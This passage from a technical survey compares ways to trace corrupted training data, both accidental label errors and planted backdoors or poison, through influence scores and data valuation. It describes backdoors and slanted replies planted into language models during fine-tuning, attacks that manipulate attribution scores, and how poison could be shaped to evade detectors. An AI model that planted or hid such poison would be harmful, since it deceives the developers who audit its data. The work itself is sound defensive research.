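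A developer with a trusted set can sum $I(z,z')$ over its examples $z'$ and treat the training examples with the highest positive totals as suspect. The trusted set must include inputs that reveal the damage, so photographs without the trigger are little help in finding a backdoor. A developer who has already seen the model make a strange mistake can instead use the input that produced it and look for the training examples that most support the wrong answer.

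TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training process. The developer saves copies of the model during training, with weights $\theta_t$, and computes

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the size of the training steps at that point. Each term estimates how much a step on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$, so here a positive score means that $z$ helps. For self-influence, the sum becomes the squared length of the example's gradient, added up over training.

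### A hundred points and one average

A small model shows which errors these scores can expose. Suppose we fit a single number $\theta$ to 100 measurements, where the good ones are all 0 and the bad ones are all 10. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\theta)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, the gradient is $\theta - x$ and the Hessian is 1. Self-influence is then $(x-\theta)^2$, the squared distance from the mean. The last two columns of the table give the influence on a trusted measurement whose value is 0, and a positive number means harm.

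| Bad points | Mean | Self-influence, bad point | Self-influence, good point | Effect of a bad point on the trusted one | Effect of a good point on the trusted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 98 | 0.01 | +0.99 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 81 | 1 | +9 | −1 |
| 40 | 4 | 36 | 16 | +24 | −16 |
| 60 | 6 | 16 | 36 | +24 | −36 |

A single bad point stands out because it barely moves the mean. Several bad points with similar values pull the mean toward themselves, which lowers their self-influence scores. Once they are the majority, the good points score higher than the bad ones, and the AUROC of self-influence drops from 1 to 0. The calculation is the same whether an attacker or a broken thermometer produced the bad values.

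Whether the bad points agree with each other matters more here than how many there are. If 30 of the 60 bad points were at 10 and the other 30 at −10, the mean would be 0. Each bad point would score 100 and each good one 0, even though most of the data is bad. Random label errors resemble these scattered points, while a planted backdoor or a consistent labeling mistake resembles bad points that are all at 10.

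A high score also doesn't prove that a point is wrong. A single correct measurement of 10, taken on an unusually hot day, would score 98 as well.

Scoring against the trusted measurement gives the right answer in every row, including the last. But if that measurement came from the same broken thermometer and was 10 instead of 0, the signs would reverse. With 60 bad points, each bad point would score −16 and look helpful, while each good point would score +24 and look harmful. The same reversal can happen when the people who check a dataset share the bias of those who labeled it.

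Deleting points one at a time also understates the effect of a group. With 40 bad points, deleting one moves the mean from 4 to 3.94, while deleting all of them moves it to 0. Yang and colleagues raise this objection to influence functions in general. Their method, Integrated Influence, changes the labels of the whole dataset to ones that carry less information, restores the original labels step by step, and adds up each example's effect over those steps.

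### Finding randomly flipped labels

Yang and colleagues compared four methods on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, after flipping 10% of the labels at random. They ranked the images by self-influence and measured the AUROC. TRAK, one of the four, saves memory by compressing the gradients with random projections.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.869 | Ran out of memory |
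| TracIn | 0.853 | 0.677 |
| TRAK | 0.866 | 0.728 |
| Integrated Influence | 0.885 | 0.736 |

The two datasets differ more than the methods do. A network trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs classifies them poorly, which probably makes correctly labeled images look suspicious too. The researchers expected random flips to stand out partly because the wrong labels share no pattern, like the scattered points at 10 and −10.

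The scores have some value even when computed on untrained networks. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, computed them on networks with random weights, again with 10% of labels flipped among 1,000 examples. TRAK, TracIn and influence functions all did better than guessing at finding the flipped labels. Some of the signal must therefore come from the data and the network's design rather than from training.

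Zhu and Cangelosi also looked for real mistakes. They computed self-influence on the original MNIST training set and inspected the 20 images with the highest scores. They judged 16 of them to be mislabeled or ambiguous, including some 3s that look more like 8s. Label errors are rare in MNIST, so a random sample of 20 would contain far fewer such images. But the researchers relied on their own judgment, and they can't tell from 20 images how many errors the ranking missed.

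These results depend on the wrong labels still being hard for the model to fit. Self-influence fails once a network has memorized them, which can happen very quickly with planted examples.

### Why planted examples can score low

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, built a test that should have been easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and added 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". These networks classified every new zero as an airplane, while networks trained without the zeros put handwritten digits into the two classes about equally often, so the planted images were clearly responsible.

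The researchers then took a new image of a zero and ranked the training images by their influence on it. None of the four standard methods they tried, including influence functions and TracIn, consistently put planted zeros in the top five, and influence functions put images of frogs there.

The cause is what Hammoudeh and Lowd call the low-loss penalty. A zero looks nothing like a frog or an airplane, so the network learns the planted label easily, and the loss on the planted images is often thousands of times smaller than on the photographs. Each gradient contains a factor that shrinks with the loss, so the better the model learns the planted images, the less important they appear in the scores.

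Their remedy, renormalization, divides each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracIn, this gives a score they call GAS:

$$\text{GAS}(z,z') = \sum_t \eta_t\, \frac{\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_t)}{\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z',\theta_t)\rVert}.$$

Suppose a planted image has a gradient of length 0.001 that points in exactly the same direction as the target's, and a difficult photograph has a gradient of length 1 that is barely aligned with the target's, with a cosine of 0.05. TracIn scores the photograph 50 times higher than the planted image, while GAS scores the planted image 20 times higher than the photograph. In the test with the zeros, renormalization raised AUPRC by up to 25 times, and the top five images were consistently zeros.

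Li and colleagues' detector for memorized human errors relies on the same correction, so the correction can help reveal both planted examples and honest mistakes. Unlike that detector, GAS needs a specific input that the model gets wrong. GAS can't replace self-influence because every gradient points in the same direction as itself, which would give all examples the same score.

### Finding an attack's target

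A developer usually doesn't know which input an attacker is after. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the same scores to find it. For an ordinary test image, many training examples have a little influence and very few have a lot. For an attacked one, the planted examples form a separate group with unusually high scores. Their procedure, FIT, works as follows:

1. Compute the GAS scores of all training examples for each test input under suspicion.
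2. Convert each score to its distance from the median, using a measure of spread that a minority of extreme values can't distort.
3. Rank the test inputs by how far out their highest scores lie. (FIT skips the few highest, so that one odd example can't decide the ranking.)
4. Take the top-ranked input, delete the training examples with extreme scores for it, and retrain. Repeat until the model changes its answer.

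FIT requires no trusted set, but the attacked input has to be among those the developer checks. FIT ranked the targets almost perfectly for three of the four attacks tested. For the fourth, a clean-label attack on images, it ranked the true target first about three times out of four. The table shows what the deletion step removed when it started from one true target.

| Attack | Planted examples | Planted examples removed | Clean examples removed | Attack success before |
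|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in spoken digits | 30 per digit, added to 3,000 clean recordings | 98.4% | 0.07% | 99.8% |
| Backdoor in photographs | 150 of 10,000 | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% |
| Poisoned movie reviews | 50, added to 67,349 clean examples | 99.6% | 0.02% | 97.9% |
| Clean-label poisoning of photographs | 50 of 25,000 | 65.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% |

The procedure doesn't stop until success on the chosen target falls to zero, so its effect on other inputs is more informative. Starting from a single target, the deletions cut the speech backdoor's overall success from 100% to 4.7% and the photograph backdoor's from 90.5% to 11.9%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by at most 0.2 points. Deep k-NN, the neighbor check, removes about 4.3% of the clean data when used against the same clean-label attack.

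Hammoudeh and Lowd also let the clean-label attacker optimize against an approximate version of GAS. The AUPRC for finding the planted images fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. The researchers expect detection to be harder when there are very few planted examples, when planted examples look no more influential than clean ones, or when planted examples make up about 10% of the data and are no longer outliers. The last case resembles the points at 10 that hide one another, although self-influence ranked those correctly until they made up half the data.

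The researchers also tested renormalization on data that nobody had tampered with. They picked a test image that networks sometimes misclassified, deleted the training images with the highest influence scores for it, and retrained. Deleting images based on renormalized scores raised the error rate at least as much as deleting images based on the original scores. This shows that the correction helps find influential groups in ordinary data, but the experiment included no deliberate or accidental faults.

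In principle, a developer could start from any wrong answer a user reports. If annotators had labeled a few hundred wolves as huskies, the developer could use a misclassified wolf as the target, and the mislabeled examples should have high influence scores for it. Scattered errors would be harder to find this way, because each one affects different inputs, so no group of examples would score high together.

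### Wrong digits and slanted instructions

Influence scores also vary with chance events in training. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a network on MNIST twice, changing only the order of two images of the digit 1. Standard methods gave one of these images a high score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. A developer who deletes the top-ranked examples after one run might have deleted different ones after another run.

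Their method, f-INE, measures how easily one could tell models trained with an example from models trained without it. Let $\alpha$ be the share of models with the example that a test mistakes for models without it, and $\beta$ the share of opposite mistakes. The score is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the test makes 16% of both mistakes, $\mu$ is about 2, meaning that the two kinds of model differ by two standard deviations. If it can do no better than guessing, $\mu$ is 0.

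Measuring this by training hundreds of models would be impractical, so f-INE estimates it from a single training run. At many points during the run, it takes a random batch of training data that includes the example and another that doesn't, and records how closely each batch's gradient matches the gradient of a test input. The score depends on how well a cutoff can separate the two sets of measurements.

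Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on both planted corruption and corruption that resembles accidents. To imitate accidents, they randomly mislabeled 20% of MNIST and 20% of CIFAR-10. Ranking examples by self-influence, f-INE found about as many wrong labels as TracIn, and on average 4% to 14% more than influence functions and TRAK.

For the second, they added biased examples, 50 about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion, to the data used to teach a language model to follow instructions. Each example paired an ordinary request with a reply that included some criticism. After training on this data, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave 40% more negative answers about Biden and 60% more about abortion. The researchers then ranked the training examples by their influence on ten multiple-choice questions about each topic.

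The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted Biden examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models, and 20% expected by chance. LESS already ignores the length of gradients, so something else must explain the improvement. Panda and colleagues point to a short story in which Biden remembers his childhood, with a few barbs near the end. Its gradient was close to ordinary on average but matched the test questions strongly at some points in training. LESS averages over training and gave the story a score of 0.04, while f-INE compares the whole distribution of values and gave it 2.64.

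Although f-INE worked on both kinds of corruption, the researchers used it differently for each. They found wrong labels through self-influence, without needing to know what was wrong, but found the biased instructions by using questions about the two topics they had poisoned. A developer who didn't suspect a slant on abortion would have no reason to write those ten questions. Panda and colleagues report no test of whether self-influence alone would find the biased replies, and the worked example suggests it might not, because the 50 replies on each topic reinforce one another.

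### Manipulating the scores

Some researchers want to use influence scores to decide how much to pay for training data, which would give people a reason to inflate them. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies a dishonest model trainer working with a data seller. The trainer leaves the data unchanged and computes the scores correctly, but searches for slightly different model weights that give a chosen example a high score.

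Yadav and colleagues tried this on simple classifiers that use image features from a larger network. In each of three datasets, they picked 50 training images and tried to move each one to the top of the ranking. They succeeded for 64% to 88% of the images while losing at most three percentage points of accuracy, and for up to 94% if accuracy could fall further. Simply training more often on the chosen image never moved it to first place. They also proved that some examples have scores that no choice of weights can change.

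Data contributors can manipulate the scores too. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers a scheme that pays for the training examples with the most influence on each test example. In one attack, a contributor trains models on similar data and adjusts its own examples until they score well. In the other, the contributor only queries the developer's existing model and alters the examples to raise the model's loss on them. This makes them outliers, which many attribution methods score highly. Changes too small to notice raised the contributor's share of the payments to between 185% and 643% of its original level.

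Self-influence can find a mislabeled cat because the example is hard for the model to fit. The outlier attack exploits the same property, since its altered example is also hard to fit. A developer therefore can't tell from a high score alone whether an example is wrong, valuable or made to look valuable.

An auditor who distrusts the trainer but has the training data could compute the scores on a different model. Zhang and colleagues found that such stand-ins work if their design is similar to the target's. For a ResNet-9 target network, the scores' rank correlation with retraining results was 0.32 for a stand-in of the same design, 0.21 for one with only 1.5% as many weights, and 0.05 for a different type of network. Yadav and colleagues' attack changes one particular set of weights, so it shouldn't affect a stand-in that someone else trains, but the stand-in would still be trained on any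 data a contributor had altered.

Accidental errors can also receive misleading influence scores, but nobody chose them to produce those scores. A developer who trains the model and worries only about accidental errors can therefore check the scores by comparing them across methods or training runs.

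## One scoring method tried on several kinds of corruption

Influence scores can find both flipped labels and planted examples, but researchers mostly computed them differently for each and tested them on different data. For a more direct comparison, *SAVA* (Kessler, Le and Nguyen, 2024) corrupted one dataset in four ways, two that imitate accidents and two that are attacks, and ranked its images with the same seven methods each time.

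Most of these methods belong to data valuation, which scores each training example by how much it helps or harms the model. The scores can be used to set prices for data, and the worst scores can also help identify examples that may be corrupted.

### What one example is worth

Data valuation usually starts from a utility function $U(S)$, typically the accuracy on a held-out validation set of a model trained on a subset $S$ of the training data. The simplest value for example $i$ is the drop in utility when $i$ is removed from the full training set $D$, $U(D) - U(D\setminus\{i\})$.

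This leave-one-out value is misleading when examples resemble one another. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time without training, and 80% of the time after training on one or both of two nearly identical photographs. Deleting one photograph leaves accuracy at 80%, so each has a value of zero, although together they raise accuracy by 30 percentage points.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, fixes this by adding the examples one at a time in a random order and averaging how much each one changes the accuracy when it arrives. Whichever photograph comes first adds 30 points and the other adds none, so each is worth 15. A mislabeled picture that costs the model 10 points whenever it arrives is worth −10. For $n$ examples, the formula is

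$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{|S|=k\\ i\notin S}}\left[U(S\cup\{i\}) - U(S)\right].$$

Calculating exact Shapley values requires training a separate model on every subset of the training data, which means 1,024 models for ten examples. KNN-Shapley avoids this training by assuming a nearest-neighbor classifier, for which a formula gives the exact values. An example gains value when nearby validation examples have the same label and loses value when they don't.

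Validation examples don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so planted examples may have values close to zero instead of clearly negative ones. The values also depend on which validation examples the developer uses. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) reports that the values shift even after harmless changes to the validation set that use data of the same kind.

### Measuring the distance to a trusted set

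*LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much each training example adds to the distance between the training data and a trusted set, without using the accuracy of the developer's model. It calculates this distance using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least work.

1. Turn every image into a list of features with a neural network, so that similar images lie close together.
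2. Measure the distance between each training label and each trusted label by comparing the images that carry them. Training images labeled "cat" should be close to trusted cats, further from trusted dogs and very far from trusted trucks.
3. Set the cost of matching a training example $(x,y)$ to a trusted example $(x',y')$ at $C = d(x,x') + c\,W(y,y')$. Here $d$ is the distance between the images' features, $W$ is the distance between the labels, and $c$ sets how much the labels count.
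4. Find the cheapest way to match the whole training set to the whole trusted set. Every example in a set carries the same weight, and an example can divide its weight among several partners.
5. Work out how the total cost would change if one training example had slightly more weight and the others slightly less.

The solution to step 4 also supplies the numbers for step 5. It gives each of the $N$ training examples a marginal cost $f_i$, and the suspicion score is

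$$s_i = f_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} f_j.$$

If nine of ten examples have a marginal cost of 1 and the tenth has a cost of 6, the tenth scores 5 and the others score about −0.56 each.

A truck labeled "deer" gets a high score because no trusted image both looks like it and has the same label. A truck that an attacker has stamped with a trigger and labeled "airplane" gets a high score for the same reason. An image full of random noise also gets one because it looks unlike every trusted image.

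Clean-label poison can stand out too. In the Poison Frogs attack, the attacker alters pictures of frogs until a network's features for them resemble those of one particular cat. A person still sees a correctly labeled frog, but the picture's features are like those of a cat mislabeled as a frog.

LAVA has to store the distance between every training example and every trusted example. With 100,000 of each, that takes at least 74 GB of memory. Kessler and colleagues propose SAVA, which divides both sets into batches and solves a small matching problem for each pair of batches. It then matches whole batches to one another and uses the result to weight the scores.

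### Four corruptions of CIFAR-10

Each experiment used up to 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10, with one of four faults:

- Wrong labels: 30% of the images got a different label, chosen at random.
- Noisy images: 30% of the images got random noise in their pixels.
- Backdoor: 10% of the images got a square of 10 by 10 pixels and the label "airplane".
- Clean-label poison: the Poison Frogs attack altered 10% of the data and left the labels alone.

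Kessler and colleagues measured the share of bad examples that appeared in the first quarter of each ranking. A random ranking would get 25%. For the two accidental faults, a perfect ranking could reach only 83%, because there were 15,000 bad images and the first quarter held only 12,500.

| Method | Wrong labels | Noisy images | Backdoor | Clean-label poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVA | High | High | High | High |
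| LAVA, averaged over batches | High | High | High | High |
| KNN-Shapley | High | Below SAVA | High | Poor |
| Data-OOB | High | Below SAVA | Poor | Poor |
| Influence functions | High | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| TracIn | No better than chance | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The seventh method, LAVA, ran out of memory on the full dataset. The version of LAVA averaged over batches did about as well as SAVA here, but did much worse with much smaller or larger batches.

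Five of the six methods in the table did well on wrong labels, three did well on the backdoor, and only two did well on the clean-label poison. A method's good result on wrong labels is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against an attack.

Data-OOB trains many decision trees on random parts of the data, then checks how often the trees that didn't train on an example predict its recorded label. Scattered errors fail that check, but a tree that has seen thousands of other images with the same square will probably predict "airplane" for the next one, which may explain why Data-OOB misses these images. KNN-Shapley may miss the poisoned frogs because their features are all close to those of a single cat. Few validation images are near them, so their values stay close to zero.

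TracIn's result on wrong labels looks odd, since it beat chance on flipped labels in other experiments. But those experiments used a different TracIn score, self-influence, while Kessler and colleagues measured each training image's influence on the validation images.

When 10% of the images are bad, even a perfect ranking would put at least 7,500 good images among the first 12,500, so picking out the bad ones would still take plenty of work.

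### Where other experiments disagree

Just and colleagues had tested LAVA on smaller attacks, using 10,000 trusted images. In a backdoor attack with 2,500 planted images, at least 80% of the planted images were among the first 10,000 in LAVA's ranking. TracIn, which also scores images against trusted ones, was the only other method that came close, although it did poorly on the backdoor in Kessler and colleagues' experiment.

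The clean-label attack altered only 50 frog images. LAVA found 40 of them after removing about 11,000 images, while a random selection of that size would have caught about 11. The ranking was therefore informative, but fewer than one in 250 of the removed images was poisoned.

LAVA was strongest on noisy images, finding all 12,500 of them in the first 15,000 images. It was weaker on wrong labels. With 2,000 trusted images, it had to flag half of the dataset to find 80% of the wrong labels, whereas flagging half at random would find about 50%.

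Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) found an even larger gap in *OpenDataVal*. They compared 11 valuation methods on training sets of 1,000 examples with 5% to 20% simulated noise, but didn't test attacks. LAVA was generally the best at finding noisy inputs but did about as well as random guessing at finding wrong labels. They suspect that its standard cost function responds mainly to the inputs. In the formula, that would mean $c$ is too small or the label distances carry too little information.

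Influence functions also did no better than random on wrong labels in this benchmark, although they matched SAVA in Kessler and colleagues' test. This may be partly because Jiang and colleagues estimated influence by training 1,000 models rather than from the gradients of one model. Data-OOB was clearly the best method for wrong labels, but no method was best at everything.

*A Unified Framework for Task-Driven Data Quality Management* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) presents DataSifter, which scores whole subsets instead of single examples. DataSifter trains models on 4,000 random subsets and measures their accuracy on 300 trusted examples. A second network learns to predict how accurate a model will be from the contents of the subset it is trained on, and DataSifter uses these predictions to search for a good subset.

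This design is partly a response to a weakness in Shapley values. Wang and colleagues proved that, for any dataset of at least four examples, there is a utility function for which choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values gives the worst possible subset of its size. Shapley values give heavy weight to an example's contribution to tiny subsets, even if it adds nothing to a subset of the size the developer wants. They also give near-copies the same score, so the top of the ranking can be full of redundant examples.

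To find 90% of the bad examples in small sets of CIFAR-10 images, DataSifter needed to inspect 51% fewer images than the other methods for a backdoor, 75% fewer for clean-label poison and 67% fewer for noisy images. When 15% of the labels in a spam dataset were wrong, other methods found more of the errors than DataSifter did. Those errors barely affected the spam filter's accuracy, so a method that looks for harmful examples was unlikely to flag them. The filter trained on DataSifter's selection was still about as accurate as filters trained using the best alternatives.

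KNN-Shapley did reasonably well on noisy images in Kessler and colleagues' experiment, but in this one it flagged many clean images before the noisy ones. The noisy images were so unlike the validation images that they got values near zero, while some clean images got negative values.

A smaller trusted set also changes the results. *KAIROS* (Zhu, Prashant and colleagues, 2025) used only 300 trusted examples in most tests. LAVA did well on Poison Frogs but poorly on a patch backdoor in 3% of the images and on a text backdoor triggered by a style of writing.

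| Experiment | Method | Wrong labels | Noisy inputs | Backdoor | Clean-label images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just and colleagues | LAVA | Best tested | Best tested | Among the best two | Best tested |
| Kessler and colleagues | SAVA | High | High | High | High |
| Jiang and colleagues | LAVA | Like random | Best tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues | LAVA | Weaker | Good on some datasets | Poor | Good |

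KAIROS, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, combines two checks in one score:

$$s(x,y) = (1-\lambda)\left[\bar k_{\text{trusted}}(x) - \bar k_{\text{train}}(x)\right] - \lambda\,\lVert e_y - \hat p(x)\rVert.$$

The part in brackets is the input's average similarity to the trusted examples minus its average similarity to the other training examples. It is low for inputs that are common in the training data but rare in the trusted set. The last part compares the probabilities $\hat p(x)$ from a classifier trained on the trusted set with the recorded label, written as a list $e_y$ with a 1 for that class and 0 elsewhere. Low scores are suspicious, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two parts.

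KAIROS ranked first in six of eight tests on noisy inputs and wrong labels. It was also the most consistent of the five methods on the attacks, although LAVA found the poisoned frogs slightly sooner. KAIROS checks inputs and labels separately, and most of the corruption in these experiments disturbed at least one of them, so its success on both kinds of corruption doesn't mean that accidents and attacks look alike. LAVA's cost function also has an input part and a label part, which probably explains why it covers more kinds of corruption than a label check.

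### Real labeling errors

Researchers created nearly all of these accidents themselves by adding random errors. The exception is Clothing1M, a collection of more than a million clothing photographs from the web, about 38% of which are mislabeled. A classifier trained on all of it was 67.6% accurate. Deleting photographs at random made no difference, but deleting the ones that SAVA ranked worst raised accuracy to as much as 70.0%.

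That is good evidence that the method helps with real mistakes, though it doesn't show how many wrong labels SAVA found. Deleting the examples with the largest prediction errors also helped, but less. SAVA had considerable help from a network trained on 47,570 photographs with clean labels, which supplied its image features.

Just and colleagues imitated another common web error, in which a search for one thing returns pictures of something else. They removed one class from CIFAR-10's list of labels and scattered its images among the other classes. The detection rate in the first 500 images was 94% for deer placed among trucks, but about 46% for cats placed among dogs. Real mistakes more often involve similar classes, like cats and dogs, so random wrong labels are again too easy a test.

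The error rate in a simulation can also mislead. Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026), in *CAVA*, applied LAVA's scoring to labels that name a class an image does *not* belong to, such as "not a truck". An annotator makes a mistake only by naming the true class. With $M$ classes and an error rate of $\eta$, the label distance has an effective weight proportional to

$$\alpha = \frac{M\eta - 1}{M - 1}.$$

With ten classes and 25% errors, $\alpha$ is 1/6 and the ranking is useful. At 10%, the turning point, $\alpha$ is zero and the labels provide no information. At 5% it is −1/18, and the method ranks mistakes as especially trustworthy. Simulations typically use error rates above the turning point, but the human error rate in Mai and colleagues' data was below it, and the ranking on that data was worse than random. The reversal is specific to "not this class" labels, but a developer who had tested the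 method only on simulated errors would have had no warning of it.

### Attacks that made detection easier

The attacks also made detection easier. CIFAR-10's training set has 5,000 frog images, so poisoning 10% of the data with altered frogs would require altering all of them. The test with 50 frogs shows that an attacker needs far fewer to get one cat image misclassified.

The choice of network may also have helped. Kessler and colleagues created the poisoned frogs with a pretrained ResNet18, and SAVA took its features from a pretrained ResNet18. If these were the same network, the detector used exactly the features that the attack had changed. A network that the attacker hadn't used might show a smaller difference, or none.

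None of the attackers tried to get a good score from the detector. Just and colleagues acknowledge that LAVA could be vulnerable to poison designed to resemble clean data. An attacker who knows roughly what the trusted set contains could create such poison by adding a penalty for distance from that set. That might weaken the attack, as it did for the label-only backdoor in Dey and Islam's experiments, but nobody seems to have measured the trade-off for LAVA or SAVA.

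### When the trusted set isn't clean

SAVA, LAVA, DataSifter and KAIROS all need examples that someone has already identified as clean, and so do many backdoor defenses. Han and colleagues list defenses that assume access to anywhere from 100 clean examples to 20% of the training data, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10.

Picking examples at random is risky. If 1% of a dataset is planted, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no planted examples, and a sample of 1,000 has almost no chance. If 250 examples in a million are planted, the chance is about 98% for a sample of 100 and 78% for a sample of 1,000.

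Zeng and colleagues also tested three other defenses, each with 1,000 trusted examples, and found damage similar to that in the detector that a single planted image ruined. One of the three, MNTD, tries to tell backdoored models from clean ones, and the other two try to remove a backdoor from a trained model.

| Defense | Planted examples among 1,000 | Measure | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set |
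|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 10 | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | Attack success | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | 8 | Attack success | 12.6% | 81.8% |

Without a defense, the attack in the last two rows succeeded 97.4% of the time. Ordinary mistakes in the trusted set seem to do less damage. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a detector whose accuracy against a simple patch backdoor fell only from 96% to 90% when 30% of its trusted examples had wrong labels.

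Zeng and colleagues didn't test data valuation, but a few planted examples in the trusted set would probably do limited harm, because optimal transport lets each trusted example take only its own share of the weight. With 10,000 trusted and 50,000 training images, one planted trusted image can be a close match for about five planted training images. If there are 5,000 planted training images, nearly all of them would still lack a close match.

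That protection disappears if the trusted set contains the same share of planted images as the training data, because the planted training images can then all be matched closely to trusted ones. It would also disappear if the same annotators labeled both sets and made the same systematic mistakes. A developer who uses a random sample of the training data as the trusted set could end up in either situation.

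Existing automatic methods for choosing clean examples were unreliable in Zeng and colleagues' tests. When an attacker had flipped labels in one class, examples chosen from that class by self-influence were 72% clean, while a random selection would have been 83% clean. Their own method, Meta-Sift, searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. A model trained on clean examples should make large errors on poisoned ones, so the training part should end up clean. Across a wide range of attacks, the examples Meta-Sift selected were 100% clean.

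### Asking a different model

A developer can also do without a trusted set by using a model that never trained on the suspect data. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write questions about each label, such as whether the object in an "airplane" picture is designed to fly. A second model that can interpret images answers the questions, and VDC flags the image if too few answers fit the label.

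On CIFAR-10 with 9% of the images planted, VDC caught 99.9% of them on average across six backdoor attacks and wrongly flagged 2.75% of the clean images. SPECTRE, which detects unusual representations, caught 77% and wrongly flagged 22%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also tested backdoor detectors on wrong labels and label-error detectors on backdoors, which researchers rarely do. Both did poorly, and neither worked well on datasets that contained both problems. VDC worked on each problem alone and on the two together. But every attack in the study changed the labels, so each planted image was also mislabeled. VDC checks whether an image fits its label, and clean-label poisons are designed to pass that check.

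## Tracing a language model's fault back to its training data

Most detectors search a whole dataset for examples that look wrong. A developer can also start from a wrong output. Suppose a chatbot gives the chemical symbol for silver as Na, which is the symbol for sodium. The developer scores every training example by how much it contributed to that answer, reads the highest-scoring ones, and deletes or corrects any that are at fault. The scores can come from the influence formula or from a measure that takes less computation, such as how closely a training example resembles the bad output.

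Accidental corruption tends to produce a symptom more easily than a backdoor does. An accidental error about silver affects answers to ordinary questions, so a user will eventually notice it. A backdoor has no visible effect until somebody uses the trigger, and the first person to use it will probably be the attacker. Some accidents go unnoticed too. If slanted training data makes a model slightly colder toward one politician, each answer may look reasonable on its own, so nobody will report it.

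### One method on planted and accidental faults

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested a tracing method called RepT on both kinds of fault. It works in four steps:

1. Choose one layer of the model. RepT takes the layer whose representations differ most from those of the layer before it, or the last layer if none stands out.
2. For each training example, record the representation of the prompt's last token (a word or part of a word). This reflects what the model has read by the time it starts to reply.
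3. Record how that layer's representation would have to change to make the first token of the recorded reply more likely.
4. Join the two lists of numbers into a signature, do the same for the bad output, and rank the training examples by how similar their signatures are to it.

With $H_{\text{last}}$ for the representation and $g_{\text{first}}$ for the gradient in step 3, the signature and the score are

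$$h(z) = \left[H_{\text{last}}(z),\, g_{\text{first}}(z)\right], \qquad \text{score} = \cos\left(h(z_{\text{train}}),\, h(z_{\text{bad}})\right).$$

Influence functions and TracIn use gradients for the model's weights instead, and a language model has billions of those.

The researchers fine-tuned three chat models, training them further on small datasets that consisted mostly of ordinary instructions with good replies. For the backdoor, they put the trigger "TY" in front of 5% of 5,000 instructions and changed the sentiment of the replies. For harmful content, they mixed 250 replies to dangerous requests into 4,750 clean examples. To imitate factual errors in scraped text, they added 100 wrong answers to 900 clean examples, replacing either silver with sodium or Canada with Korea.

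The table gives the AUPRC for finding the bad examples. The ranges cover the three models, and the gradient column shows the best result from any gradient method on any model.

| Fault | Bad examples | How often the model showed the fault | RepT | Best gradient method | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 250 of 5,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.11 | About 0.05 |
| Harmful replies | 250 of 5,000 | 99–100% | 1.00 | 0.73 | About 0.05 |
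| Silver as sodium | 100 of 1,000 | 80–87% | 0.99–1.00 | 0.72 | About 0.10 |
| Canada as Korea | 100 of 1,000 | 78–80% | 0.93–0.96 | 0.75 | About 0.10 |

RepT did nearly as well on the simulated accidents as on the backdoor attack. The gradient methods were moderately good at finding factual errors but close to useless on the backdoor, so a developer who had tested one of them only on errors would have badly overestimated its ability to trace the attack.

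Part of the problem is that short replies tend to have larger weight gradients, which raises their ranking whatever they contain. LESS, which ignores gradient size, was the best of the gradient methods on harmful replies but still failed on the backdoor. The researchers attribute that failure to how similar the poisoned and clean examples were.

RepT was also fast, taking 22 minutes on a model with 7 billion weights, compared with 20 hours for an influence function. It can score individual words too. In one wrong answer about silver, it singled out "Na", which would let a developer correct the example instead of deleting it.

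*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) reports a similar split with images. The researchers planted 50 images with a trigger in each class of CIFAR-10, then used a test image with the same trigger to search for the relevant planted images. The 50 training images with representations most similar to the test image's included 98.5% of them. An influence function found 5.8%, and TRAK did no better than guessing. Their own method, which found all of them, measures how much more uncertain the model would be about the test image without a given set of training images.

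Both experiments make the search easier than it would be in practice. In one, the bad output came from an input with the trigger, so a method only had to find other inputs with it. In the other, the 900 general instructions probably include very few questions about silver, so finding the questions about silver is almost the same as finding the errors. The factual errors were also all the same substitution, unlike the scattered mistakes in web text.

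### Harmless examples that contain the trigger

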